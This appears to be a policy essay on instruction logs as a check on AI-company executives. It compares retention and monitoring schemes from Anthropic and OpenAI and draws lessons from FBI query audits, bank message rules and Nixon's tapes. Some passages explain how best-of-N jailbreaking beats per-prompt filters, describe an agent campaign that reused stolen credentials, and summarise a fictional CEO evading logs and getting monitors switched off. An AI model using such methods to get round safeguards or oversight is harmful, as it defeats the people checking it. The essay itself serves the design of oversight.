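A law could get much of the benefit with less of the danger by separating record-keeping from access to the records. Companies would have to log internal instructions and keep the logs for several years. Each day they would send the regulator a 32-byte hash of the log, which adds up to less than 12 kilobytes a year, so that the regulator could detect later changes.

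Officials could search a few fields at any time, such as who used a guardrail-free model and who approved it. To read the text of an instruction, they would need a stated cause and the consent of a court or another body that the administration does not control. The log would also record their searches, so that a later government or a judge could see what they had looked for.

New York can go furthest in this direction without new legislation, because its regulator may add reporting requirements by rule. But that power covers reporting and publication, so a company could argue that the regulator can't make it create a log it has chosen not to keep. If that argument succeeded, the legislature would have to require the log.

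## What does keeping the record cost in privacy?

A law that made AI companies keep every internal instruction for several years would preserve the executive's four requests, along with what thousands of his colleagues typed, though few of them have any power over how a model behaves. Recording an entry takes almost no money or computing time, but the people whose words or names are in it lose privacy for as long as somebody can read them.

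### Who bears the cost

A law firm's prompts contain its clients' plans and a hospital's contain diagnoses, so an AI company that stores prompts from business customers has information about people who never dealt with the company. Those people have the least say over what is kept. If a clerk pastes a patient's complaint into a chat, the patient doesn't know that the log exists, so she can't ask anyone to delete the entry.

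When an employee works with an agent, the log records every question she asks, every mistake she corrects and how long she takes over each. A company may collect these records to catch sabotage and later use them to rank its staff. Employers in Europe cannot freely monitor staff. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company told him beforehand how far its monitoring would go.

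A single query can expose a whistleblower or a journalist's source. Suppose an engineer notices that an hour of logs is missing and asks the company's model whether California law protects her if she reports it. Even if she reports it through the company's anonymous channel, the query log has her name beside the question. A journalist who asks a chatbot to summarise a leaked memo leaves its text with the provider. If the memo's author gave each recipient a slightly different version, that text identifies the source.

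An executive hunting for the source could search the log for everyone who had mentioned the memo. A log meant to constrain him would give him a list of suspects. To prevent this, a company has to restrict who can search the log as well as who can edit it, and record every search.

Users may also be surprised by who reads their conversations for routine purposes. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. They allege that people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

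### The 30-day rule

Many businesses used Claude under zero data retention, so Anthropic did not store their prompts or the answers after the model replied. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that offering this to every customer would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It finished an internal report on the question on 29 March. In May it decided not to set a public goal, saying it had already begun a major project to change retention for certain future models.

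The new rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs are now stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Customers with zero retention could keep it only for older models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

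Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 works is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). A filter that checks each version separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect that the versions are part of the same attack.

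A provider could detect crude repetition by counting each account's blocked requests without storing any text, but it would miss an attacker who divides the work into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several stolen accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's argument for keeping the text is convincing for attacks like this. Thirty days of retention is still short for catching someone who plots slowly. If an executive at one of Anthropic's customers spread four requests over six weeks, the first would probably be deleted before he made the last.

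By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after a flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

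The log of reviewers' access is itself a small instruction log, and it provides a check on the people who might be tempted to misuse that access. Anthropic calls it "tamper-proof", which is a stronger claim than cryptography alone can support. The company mentions no witness that holds the log's hashes, so customers have to trust that nobody senior to the reviewers can rewrite it. Eligible customers can get their own record of access, which would help them notice a discrepancy.

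### Why customers objected

Customers in regulated industries objected most. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that they generally understood the reason for the rule but found it hard to use models that stored their data. A bank that lets another company handle its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Many firms also have to control who sees privileged legal material, inside information or drug safety reports. They wanted any human review to be done by their own staff, who were already trained and cleared.

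*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led Microsoft to restrict its own staff's use of the models. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets companies store personal data if they have a lawful basis, limit the purpose and keep it no longer than necessary, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too sweeping. But even if the law allowed the storage, a firm that had promised its clients zero retention would have broken that promise.

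On 19 August, OpenAI said it expected to offer its most advanced models without keeping business customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this position with Anthropic's. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

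Anthropic's 30-day rule remains in force, although Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic repealed it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists at least 30 days as the default for every model of this class, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. The temporary exception covers only the Fable models and only a customer's internal business applications. Large companies had the bargaining power to get it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June policy continues for subscribers who are not enterprises, so Anthropic still retains individuals' chats.

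### Checking use without handing over the text

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the stored text from Anthropic to the customer. From the company's own account and Pogorelec's, it works like this:

1. An employee sends a prompt and Claude answers. The usual live filters still apply.
2. The prompt and answer go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's key.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as signs of a cyberattack or a stolen login.
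4. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses.
5. The customer's security team looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

"Zero retention" here means that Anthropic keeps nothing. Customers must still store the text on their own servers for 30 days, as Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) explains. Anthropic's software also has to process the text to check it, so the customer relies on that software not to retain it.

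OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's with a key only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can choose to share the text if it wants to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people to review because the law requires it to report such material.

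| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, with category and severity also going to OpenAI |
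| Status in early December 2026 | The default for covered models | Public beta | Available to approved customers |

Both systems are running, but neither is open to everyone. Anthropic's system reached its first customers on 23 November. Two days later, Pogorelec reported that it was in public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. OpenAI had planned to start in September. Its developer documentation now lists the system among the controls that approved customers can set up, and refers them to a technical white paper.

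According to the documentation, OpenAI may also make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after telling them in writing. In one version, it then keeps their text in encrypted logs that people may not read unless the law requires it. In another, its staff can read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI may impose this second version if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

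Both systems improve privacy but weaken a check on the customer's leaders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff." If a bank's chief executive misuses the model, the alert goes to people who work for him. Under the June rule, a reviewer at Anthropic could have read the flagged conversation. Under OpenAI's design, one outsider still knows that something happened and how serious it looked. Anthropic could copy that feature without seeing any customer's text.

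### What a court wanted with 20 million chats

Once a company has stored conversations, other people find uses for them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their work.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. She still had no clear answer on 13 May, when she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025). The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

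OpenAI objected that it already had "tens of billions of conversations", so the few it had deleted could not matter much, according to the 16 May order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Wang declined to change her ruling. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). For several months, when a user deleted a chat, it disappeared from view but OpenAI kept a copy for the lawsuit.

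OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from listed accounts. OpenAI said in an update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September.

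By then the two sides were fighting over access to the older chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers. OpenAI offered to search for and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, but Wang rejected this. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she also refused to reconsider her order, finding that the records were relevant and that several safeguards protected users, including the removal of identifying details.

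Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected OpenAI's argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy. Mealey's *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that he found Wang had not ignored less burdensome options.

On 9 July 2026, after the handover, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accused of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to a Ukrainian article, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), the publishers had first asked for 120 million chats and settled for 20 million. They say OpenAI removed so much from these that the court called them unusable. They also allege that OpenAI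 already had about 78 million anonymised chats, which it had used internally to estimate how far ChatGPT infringed copyright. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

None of the people who typed those chats was a party to the case. Removing their names protects them only partly, because someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still be recognisable. If one chat in 10,000 identified its writer in this way, a sample of 20 million would contain 2,000 such chats. The case also exposes a weakness in promises to delete data after 30 days, since Anthropic and OpenAI both make an exception for legal duties. A court can therefore order a company to keep stored text for longer, although it can't make the company produce text it never stored.

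### Studying the crowd

Publishing only totals is one way to learn from conversations without having people read them. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic, while leaving out personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system drops groups that come from too few people, and another check removes summaries that could still identify somebody. Analysts can then see, for example, what share of chats concern debugging web software.

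Clio can expose misuse that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic reported finding a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked acceptable alone. For such investigations, a few authorised staff need to be able to trace grouped conversations to the accounts they came from, which gives up some privacy.

The minimum group size is the main obstacle to using Clio on an instruction log. If Clio shows only groups of at least 50 people, the rule that protects individual users' privacy will also hide the executive's four requests, because they all come from one person. Totals are more useful for telling outsiders how a company uses its models. A board could learn that 3 per cent of work on guardrail-free models came from outside the safety team, then ask an auditor to find out who was responsible.

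### Sealing the log

A company could instead keep the full text but encrypt it so that no one person can open it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 42 and the line is

y = 42 + 17x

The company gives one point on the line to each of three people: (1, 59), (2, 76) and (3, 93). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 42. Someone with only one point learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing at all. A company can require three people out of five by using a curve with one bend instead of a line.

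For executives' instructions, the five could be the head of internal audit, an outside auditor, a staff representative, a retired judge and a board member. The chief executive could not open the log to look for a whistleblower unless three of them agreed, and an investigation could still go ahead if two were ill or refused. The choice of people matters more than the mathematics, because the split key protects nobody if the chief executive appoints all five.

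Sealing also makes it harder to know when to look, because nobody can spot a suspicious request in text they can't read. A company could leave a few fields open, such as the person, the time, the model and the approvals, and unseal the text only if these look odd. Or an automated monitor could read each instruction just before the system seals it and flag it without quoting it, much as the two new systems for business customers do. Either way, the text is briefly readable, and an administrator who controls that machine could copy it then. Anyone who reads an entry after the key-holders open it can also copy it, so each entry should have its own key.

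### Erasing an entry from a log that nobody may change

The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but a tamper-evident log is designed to reveal any change to an old entry. A company that encrypts each entry with a separate key can meet an erasure request by destroying that entry's key, which leaves the log unchanged.

Suppose a clerk at a German insurer tells an agent on 3 March: "Summarise Anna Keller's psychiatric claim and suggest grounds for refusing it." This becomes entry 5 in the log. The system encrypts the text T with a random key k₅ that it uses for nothing else, and hashes the result:

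C₅ = Encrypt(k₅, T)

a₅ = H(C₅)

The log stores C₅ with the clerk's name, the time and the model. The Merkle tree covers the hash a₅, and the key k₅ stays in a separate key store. In June, Keller asks the insurer to erase what it holds about her in the log.

1. The insurer searches for entries that mention her. It has to decrypt text to do this, so it records the search.
2. It decides whether it may erase them. The law makes exceptions, for example for data that somebody needs for a legal claim. If Keller is contesting the refusal, she may want entry 5 preserved as evidence.
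3. If it goes ahead, two people approve the deletion, and the insurer destroys k₅ and every backup of it.
4. It adds a new entry saying that it destroyed the key to entry 5, when, why and on whose approval.

An auditor who later checks entry 5 finds that C₅ still hashes to a₅ and that the tree still produces the same root. She knows that the clerk gave this model an instruction on 3 March, but nobody can tell her what it was.

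Encrypting the text before hashing it prevents people from using the hash to check guesses about what the text says. If the insurer had hashed the readable text, anyone who guessed the clerk's usual phrasing could try it with each customer's name. An ordinary computer can test 200,000 customers' names in about a second. With the encrypted text hashed instead, the guesser would also need the random key.

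Destroying a key does not erase copies of the text elsewhere. The agent's summary may be in a claims file, a reviewer may have pasted the prompt into an email, and k₅ itself may survive in a forgotten backup. Somebody may also learn to break the encryption decades from now, so a cautious company would delete C₅ as well and keep only its hash. An auditor could still check the other entries.

The executive would also benefit from having his four instructions erased, and he could request this because they are personal data about him. The company could refuse because it needs them to investigate misconduct, but it might agree if he controls it. The two people who approve a deletion should therefore not report to the person whose orders are in the entry, and an auditor should treat a cluster of destroyed keys as a warning sign.

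The insurer can also avoid destroying more than it has to by encrypting Keller's name and diagnosis under one key and the rest of the instruction under another. It can then erase only the first key to protect her privacy. The entry will still show that the clerk asked for grounds to refuse somebody's claim, so an auditor can ask the clerk about the request.

### Recording more about people with more power

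All these compromises treat everybody's entries alike. A company could instead record people according to what they can make a model do. Forethought's proposals lean this way, since they ask for the closest logging on guardrail-free models. A full scheme could look like this:

| Who gives the instruction | What the log keeps | How long | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users and customers | Account, time, model and alerts, with the text in the customer's own storage where possible | 30 days | The customer, or a reviewer after a serious flag |
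| Staff using an ordinary model | The same fields, with the text sealed | 1 year | Key-holders, after a flag |
| Staff changing standing instructions, filters or training data | Full text and approvals | 5 years | Internal audit |
| Executives, and anyone using a guardrail-free model | Full text, approvals and resulting actions | 5 years | Internal audit and an outside auditor |

This puts the loss of privacy on the people who can do the most damage. They are also few, well paid and can agree to it when they take the job. The engineer who asked about whistleblower law would be in the second row. Her question would be sealed, and an executive could not search for it without the key-holders' cooperation.

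It also makes reading everything practical. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff who each give 200 instructions a day, and 60 of them are in the bottom two rows. The whole staff gives a million instructions a day, and those 60 give 12,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, reading only the 60 people's instructions would produce 12 false alarms a day instead of about 1,000, few enough for one person to check carefully in a morning.

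Job titles are a poor way to decide who goes in which row, because an executive could have an assistant type his requests, and the assistant's text would be sealed. The level of logging should instead depend on a person's permissions. Any change to training data should get a full entry, even if an intern makes it, and anyone acting for an executive should get the executive's level of logging. Each change to the list of permissions also needs an entry and approval from somebody outside the executives' row.

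Full logs of executives' prompts would expose other people as well as the executives. If a chief executive asks about an employee's illness, a possible merger or a lawyer's advice, an auditor would see all of it. Encrypting names separately would help protect the employee's privacy. An independent lawyer could read any entry involving legal advice first and pass on only what the auditor is allowed to see.

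Light logs for ordinary users have a drawback too. Anthropic argued for the 30-day rule on the grounds that people with no position in any company can use a strong model for espionage or extortion, and that a record without text would miss many of them. So under the arrangement in the top row of the table, software can still read ordinary users' text for a month. Ordinary users still gain some privacy, because people seldom see the text and nobody can go back a year later to find out what they asked.

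## Have records restrained people in power elsewhere?

No AI company has published evidence that recording its executives' instructions changes what they ask for. Governments and banks have recorded people with authority for much longer, and some of the results are public, covering bankers' chats, Richard Nixon's taped conversations, officials' conversations with ChatGPT since 2025, and the FBI's searches of intercepted messages.

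### What an FBI agent has to write down

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each person. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same databases, which FBI staff can search by name, phone number or email address. Staff are supposed to search only when specific facts give them reason to expect foreign intelligence. Until 2019 the FBI, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), did not make its staff write those facts down. The court that supervises the programme objected in 2018 that this made the searches hard to check.

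*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, describes the FBI's current rules. Before searching for information about an American, an employee must enter the facts that justify the search and the name of the lawyer who approved it. The FBI keeps these with the search term, the date and the employee's identity, and few organisations keep anything closer to a full instruction log. A search for a politician or a journalist also needs the approval of the FBI's deputy director. Justice Department lawyers who work outside the FBI then read every search labelled as being about an American, and report violations to the court and to Congress.

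### What the audits found

In the year from April 2024, the lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches and found that 127 broke a rule, or 1.4 per cent. Of these, 68 failed the legal test for a search. Typing errors accounted for 37 of the 68, and in 13 the employee had not narrowed the search properly. The other 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. In 2021, 9.4 per cent of the searches that the lawyers checked had failed the legal test.

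The number of searches fell even more steeply. The table combines the inspector general's figures with those in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

| Year to November | Searches about Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None (staff had picked a reason from a menu since 2019) |
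| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data left out of searches by default, lawyers approve large batches, staff give reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless searches, reasons required before the search runs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer approves every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI starts to record searches made with a filter tool |

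The total for 2021 is misleading because most of that year's increase came from batches of searches in one hacking investigation. Searches still fell by 86 per cent between 2020 and 2022, mostly because the software's default setting changed. Until mid-2021, employees who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they excluded it, and some didn't know they were searching it. The court called the new default the only apparent explanation for the first sharp drop.

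Requiring FBI staff to give written reasons did little at first. Staff could choose a reason from a menu, and during 2020 and 2021 they ran improper searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on people arrested during protests, and on members of Congress. Some later found ways to read the results without entering a reason. The error rate fell after the FBI required employees to give reasons in their own words. The inspector general's office thinks this probably helped, by making staff think first and by giving auditors something to judge. It did not try to measure the effect, because the FBI had introduced so many reforms within a few years.

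Staff generally don't have to justify searches about foreigners in writing or get them approved. The lawyers examined 10,667 of these searches and, leaving aside 64 that were really about Americans, found that 85 broke the rules, or 0.8 per cent. That is almost the same as the 0.7 per cent of searches about Americans that failed the legal test. The comparison is imperfect, because it is easier to justify looking for a foreigner in a foreign intelligence database, and harder for an auditor to spot a bad search when no reason is recorded. But it suggests that defaults, training and the threat of punishment account for much of the improvement.

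The FBI may also have stopped running some searches that it should have run. Several officials feared that staff were missing threats because they were tired of paperwork and audits, or afraid of what some called "FISA jail", the loss of access after a bad search. None of the interviewees who run searches admitted to holding back. Nobody has studied how many of the searches that stopped were improper and how many were useful, so the lower total is not a measure of success.

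### The searches that left no record

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. An employee could open a list of people in contact with a surveillance target, pick one and read that person's messages. The software treated this as sorting results, so it did not ask for a reason or approval and kept no record. The lawyers decided each use was a new search. They thought most would have been lawful, because the filter only narrowed a search somebody had already run, but they had no data to check this. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with recording added.

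The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, argues that the 2024 total is therefore incomplete and the reported improvement can't be taken at face value. Recorded searches fell by about 51,600 between 2023 and 2024. If each of the roughly 2,000 people running searches had moved one search a fortnight to the filter to avoid the new approval rule, that would account for the entire fall. There is no evidence that they did, but the record can't rule it out.

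The problem persisted. On 2 April 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that the FBI now recorded and restricted use of the filter. A week later, according to The American Prospect (2026), the New York Times revealed that the court had objected in March to agencies' tools for processing the raw data. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says that the FBI had a second, similar filter and that the NSA and the CIA also used such tools.

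The public can't check this, because the ruling is still secret. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), citing a report in WIRED, gives 13 September as the deadline for publishing it. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the text. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that surveillance can continue until the court's existing orders expire.

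The Brennan Center wants Congress to require a warrant before anyone reads an American's messages. A judge would then have to approve the search beforehand, which is a stronger check than an audit up to six months later. But a warrant rule would have the same gap, because the software wouldn't prompt for a warrant if it didn't classify a click as a search.

The FBI's records also reveal more about agents than about their superiors. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had turned down several sensitive requests, but the FBI could not supply examples because it tracks only approved requests. His successor declined to be interviewed. An agency's leaders can also weaken a check on their staff without altering the records. The FBI's internal audit unit for national security had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies,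 and in 2025 the bureau moved to abolish the senior post that led the audit office.

### Bankers who changed apps

US rules require brokers to keep their business messages, generally for at least three years, so that regulators can check them for fraud. For years, many bankers and traders did business over WhatsApp and private texts, which their firms did not store. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began bringing cases against these firms in December 2021. By the end of its 2024 financial year, it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, according to an SEC statement quoted by the law firm BCLP.

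More cases followed the same pattern. In the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024), the firms admitted widespread and long-standing recordkeeping failures. The SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) announced another round of penalties the following January. The average penalty fell from about $15 million to about $5 million, but the firms were different, so the drop doesn't show that bankers had gone back to recorded channels.

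The totals also don't show how much wrongdoing the private messages contained. The SEC did not have to prove any, because failing to keep the messages was itself the offence. This is the most useful feature of the rule, because leaving the recorded channel would be a good defence if a regulator had to prove what somebody said in an unrecorded conversation.

The involvement of senior staff made the problem worse. In the first big case, against JPMorgan's brokerage arm, the SEC found that managing directors and supervisors had used their own phones for business, although they were supposed to enforce the rule. In later cases, the firms had to collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of staff that included senior bankers.

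The fines in these totals fell on firms and therefore largely on their shareholders. A banker who expects his employer to pay has less reason to change his habits than an FBI agent who may lose access to a database he needs for his job. Enforcement also depends on who runs the regulator. A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms* (2025) notes that the January settlements came a week before the SEC's chair was due to step down.

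### A president who owned the tapes

In February 1971 the Secret Service installed hidden microphones in Richard Nixon's White House. Those in the Oval Office switched on when someone spoke, so nobody chose which conversations to record. By July 1973 the system had recorded about 3,700 hours.

Nixon knew that microphones were making an almost complete record of his conversations, but this did not restrain him. He thought of the tapes as his property, so he expected to decide who would ever hear them. On 17 June 1972, police caught burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Six days later, on tape, Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to stop investigating the break-in.

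Investigators learned of the tapes in July 1973, when Senate staff asked a former aide, Alexander Butterfield, whether the White House recorded conversations. Nixon refused to hand over the tapes and ordered the attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who had demanded them. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The Justice Department's third-ranking official then dismissed Cox.

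Public anger then forced Nixon to surrender some recordings. One of them, from three days after the break-in, had a gap of 18½ minutes in a conversation with his chief of staff. Nixon's secretary said she might have erased about five minutes by accident. A panel of six technical experts concluded that somebody had made at least five separate erasures by operating the recorder's controls by hand. Nobody has established who did it or recovered the words. The obvious tampering badly hurt Nixon politically, but that part of the conversation was lost because nobody outside the White House had a copy.

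Nixon next tried publishing transcripts that his own staff had edited. The House Judiciary Committee had some of the same tapes, and its transcripts included damaging passages missing from his. On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that he had to hand over recordings of 64 conversations for a criminal trial. The one about the CIA became public on 5 August, more than two years after he gave the order, and he left office four days later. In September he made an agreement with the government that would have led to the tapes' eventual destruction, but Congress passed a law to take custody of them.

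### A minister's questions to ChatGPT

In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published prompts that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT. The magazine had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for recorded information. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

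These questions are harmless, and their release shows only that a minister's instructions to an AI system can count as official records. His department rejected a wider request because his history mixed personal and official prompts, then released the official ones after the magazine narrowed its request. Someone in government therefore decided which prompts were official, and outsiders could not check that decision. The release was one department's decision, not a court ruling, so it doesn't bind other departments. They can refuse such requests if, for example, the search would cost too much or the material concerns policy that ministers are still forming.

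American cities have released far more. In August 2025 journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters in Washington state, reported on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Officials had used ChatGPT to draft emails to residents, speeches and policy documents. Residents could then compare a letter from city hall with the prompt used to draft it.

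Freedom of information laws let outsiders whom the official didn't choose read the records, and most of the proposals for AI companies lack such readers. But somebody has to know what to ask for, and the official has to have used an account that the public body can search. An official who fears embarrassment can use a private account, much as the bankers did. These laws also don't cover a private AI company's own files.

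### What the records that worked had in common

| Case | Did people have to use the recorded channel? | Who else read the record? | Penalty | Who held the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI searches | Yes, except for the filters | Justice Department lawyers and a court | Retraining, loss of access or discipline | The FBI |
| Bankers' messages | Yes, but many ignored the rule | Regulators | Large fines on firms | The firm, or nobody |
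| Nixon's tapes | No, but most Oval Office talk was recorded | Nobody until 1973, then prosecutors and Congress | Loss of office | Nixon, until a court stepped in |
| Officials' prompts | It depends on the employer | Anyone who asks | Mainly embarrassment | The public body or its AI supplier |

The FBI's record of staff searches is the best example of a record that changed behaviour before anything went badly wrong. Staff could not run an ordinary search without making an entry, somebody outside the FBI read the record, and staff could lose their access over a careless search. Who held the record mattered less there, because agents cannot edit the FBI's databases. In Nixon's case it was the most important factor, because he could stop anyone else from reading the record for as long as he held it.

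The definition of a required channel also needs to cover what people do, whatever tool they use. The FBI's rule covered searches, but its software didn't count using the filter as a search. An AI company that logs its chat window may make the same mistake with a scheduled agent or a training script. The banking rule covered business messages on any device, so the SEC could treat a text from a private phone as a violation.

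### Where AI is different

The FBI's auditors could read every search because there were only 9,089 a year, or about 25 a day. A company whose staff give AI systems a million instructions a day produces 9,089 in 13 minutes, and some of them are far harder to judge than a search term with a reason beside it.

Earlier records also caught people who relied on others to carry out their orders. Nixon needed his chief of staff to speak to the CIA, and when he wanted Cox dismissed, two officials gave up their jobs rather than do it. His former lawyer John Dean testified about the cover-up before anyone outside the White House knew of the tapes. Investigators used Dean's account to work out which of the 3,700 hours of tape they needed, and the tapes then showed who was telling the truth. If an executive gives the same kind of order to an AI agent, there may be no witness like Dean, so investigators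 would have to use the log to discover the plot as well as to prove it.

Every text a banker sent had a second copy on the recipient's phone, so a regulator who couldn't get it from one phone could look for it on the other. The recipient might also report it. A session with an unlogged copy of a model may have no human recipient, and an executive who controls the machine may control every record of what he asked.

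Reviewers also have less time with AI agents, which can finish a task within an hour. The law gave the Justice Department up to 180 days to audit an FBI search, and the courts took two years to reach Nixon's order. AI companies do have one advantage, because they can set their servers to reject any instruction that isn't logged, whereas the banks could not stop a trader from using his own phone.

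## What if the person being recorded controls the log?

A chief executive, unlike an engineer, can choose who runs the log, set the budget of the people who read it, and order changes to how it works. This makes the log an even weaker check on the people at the top, and a critic could fairly call it one more way for managers to watch employees.

Davidson told AXRP that the chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional chief executive who gets round a log by using a private model that never refuses and keeps no record of their conversations. The company's monitors could still expose him, so he tells a few compliant employees that he is running a secret inquiry into spies, and they help him get the oversight lifted. The story assumes that one company has a commanding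 lead and that its models are obedient but hard to inspect. The team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive makes himself dictator, if AI does not take over by itself, range from 2 to 20 per cent. But he exploits an ordinary weakness, which is that the people who could switch off the record work for him.

A log can restrain a powerful person only if four assumptions hold:

1. Every instruction passes through the log.
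2. The entries are true when somebody writes them.
3. A copy lies beyond that person's reach.
4. An independent reader can act on what it contains.

A company's leader can undermine all four, and a head of government has further ways to do it.

### Instructions that never reach the log

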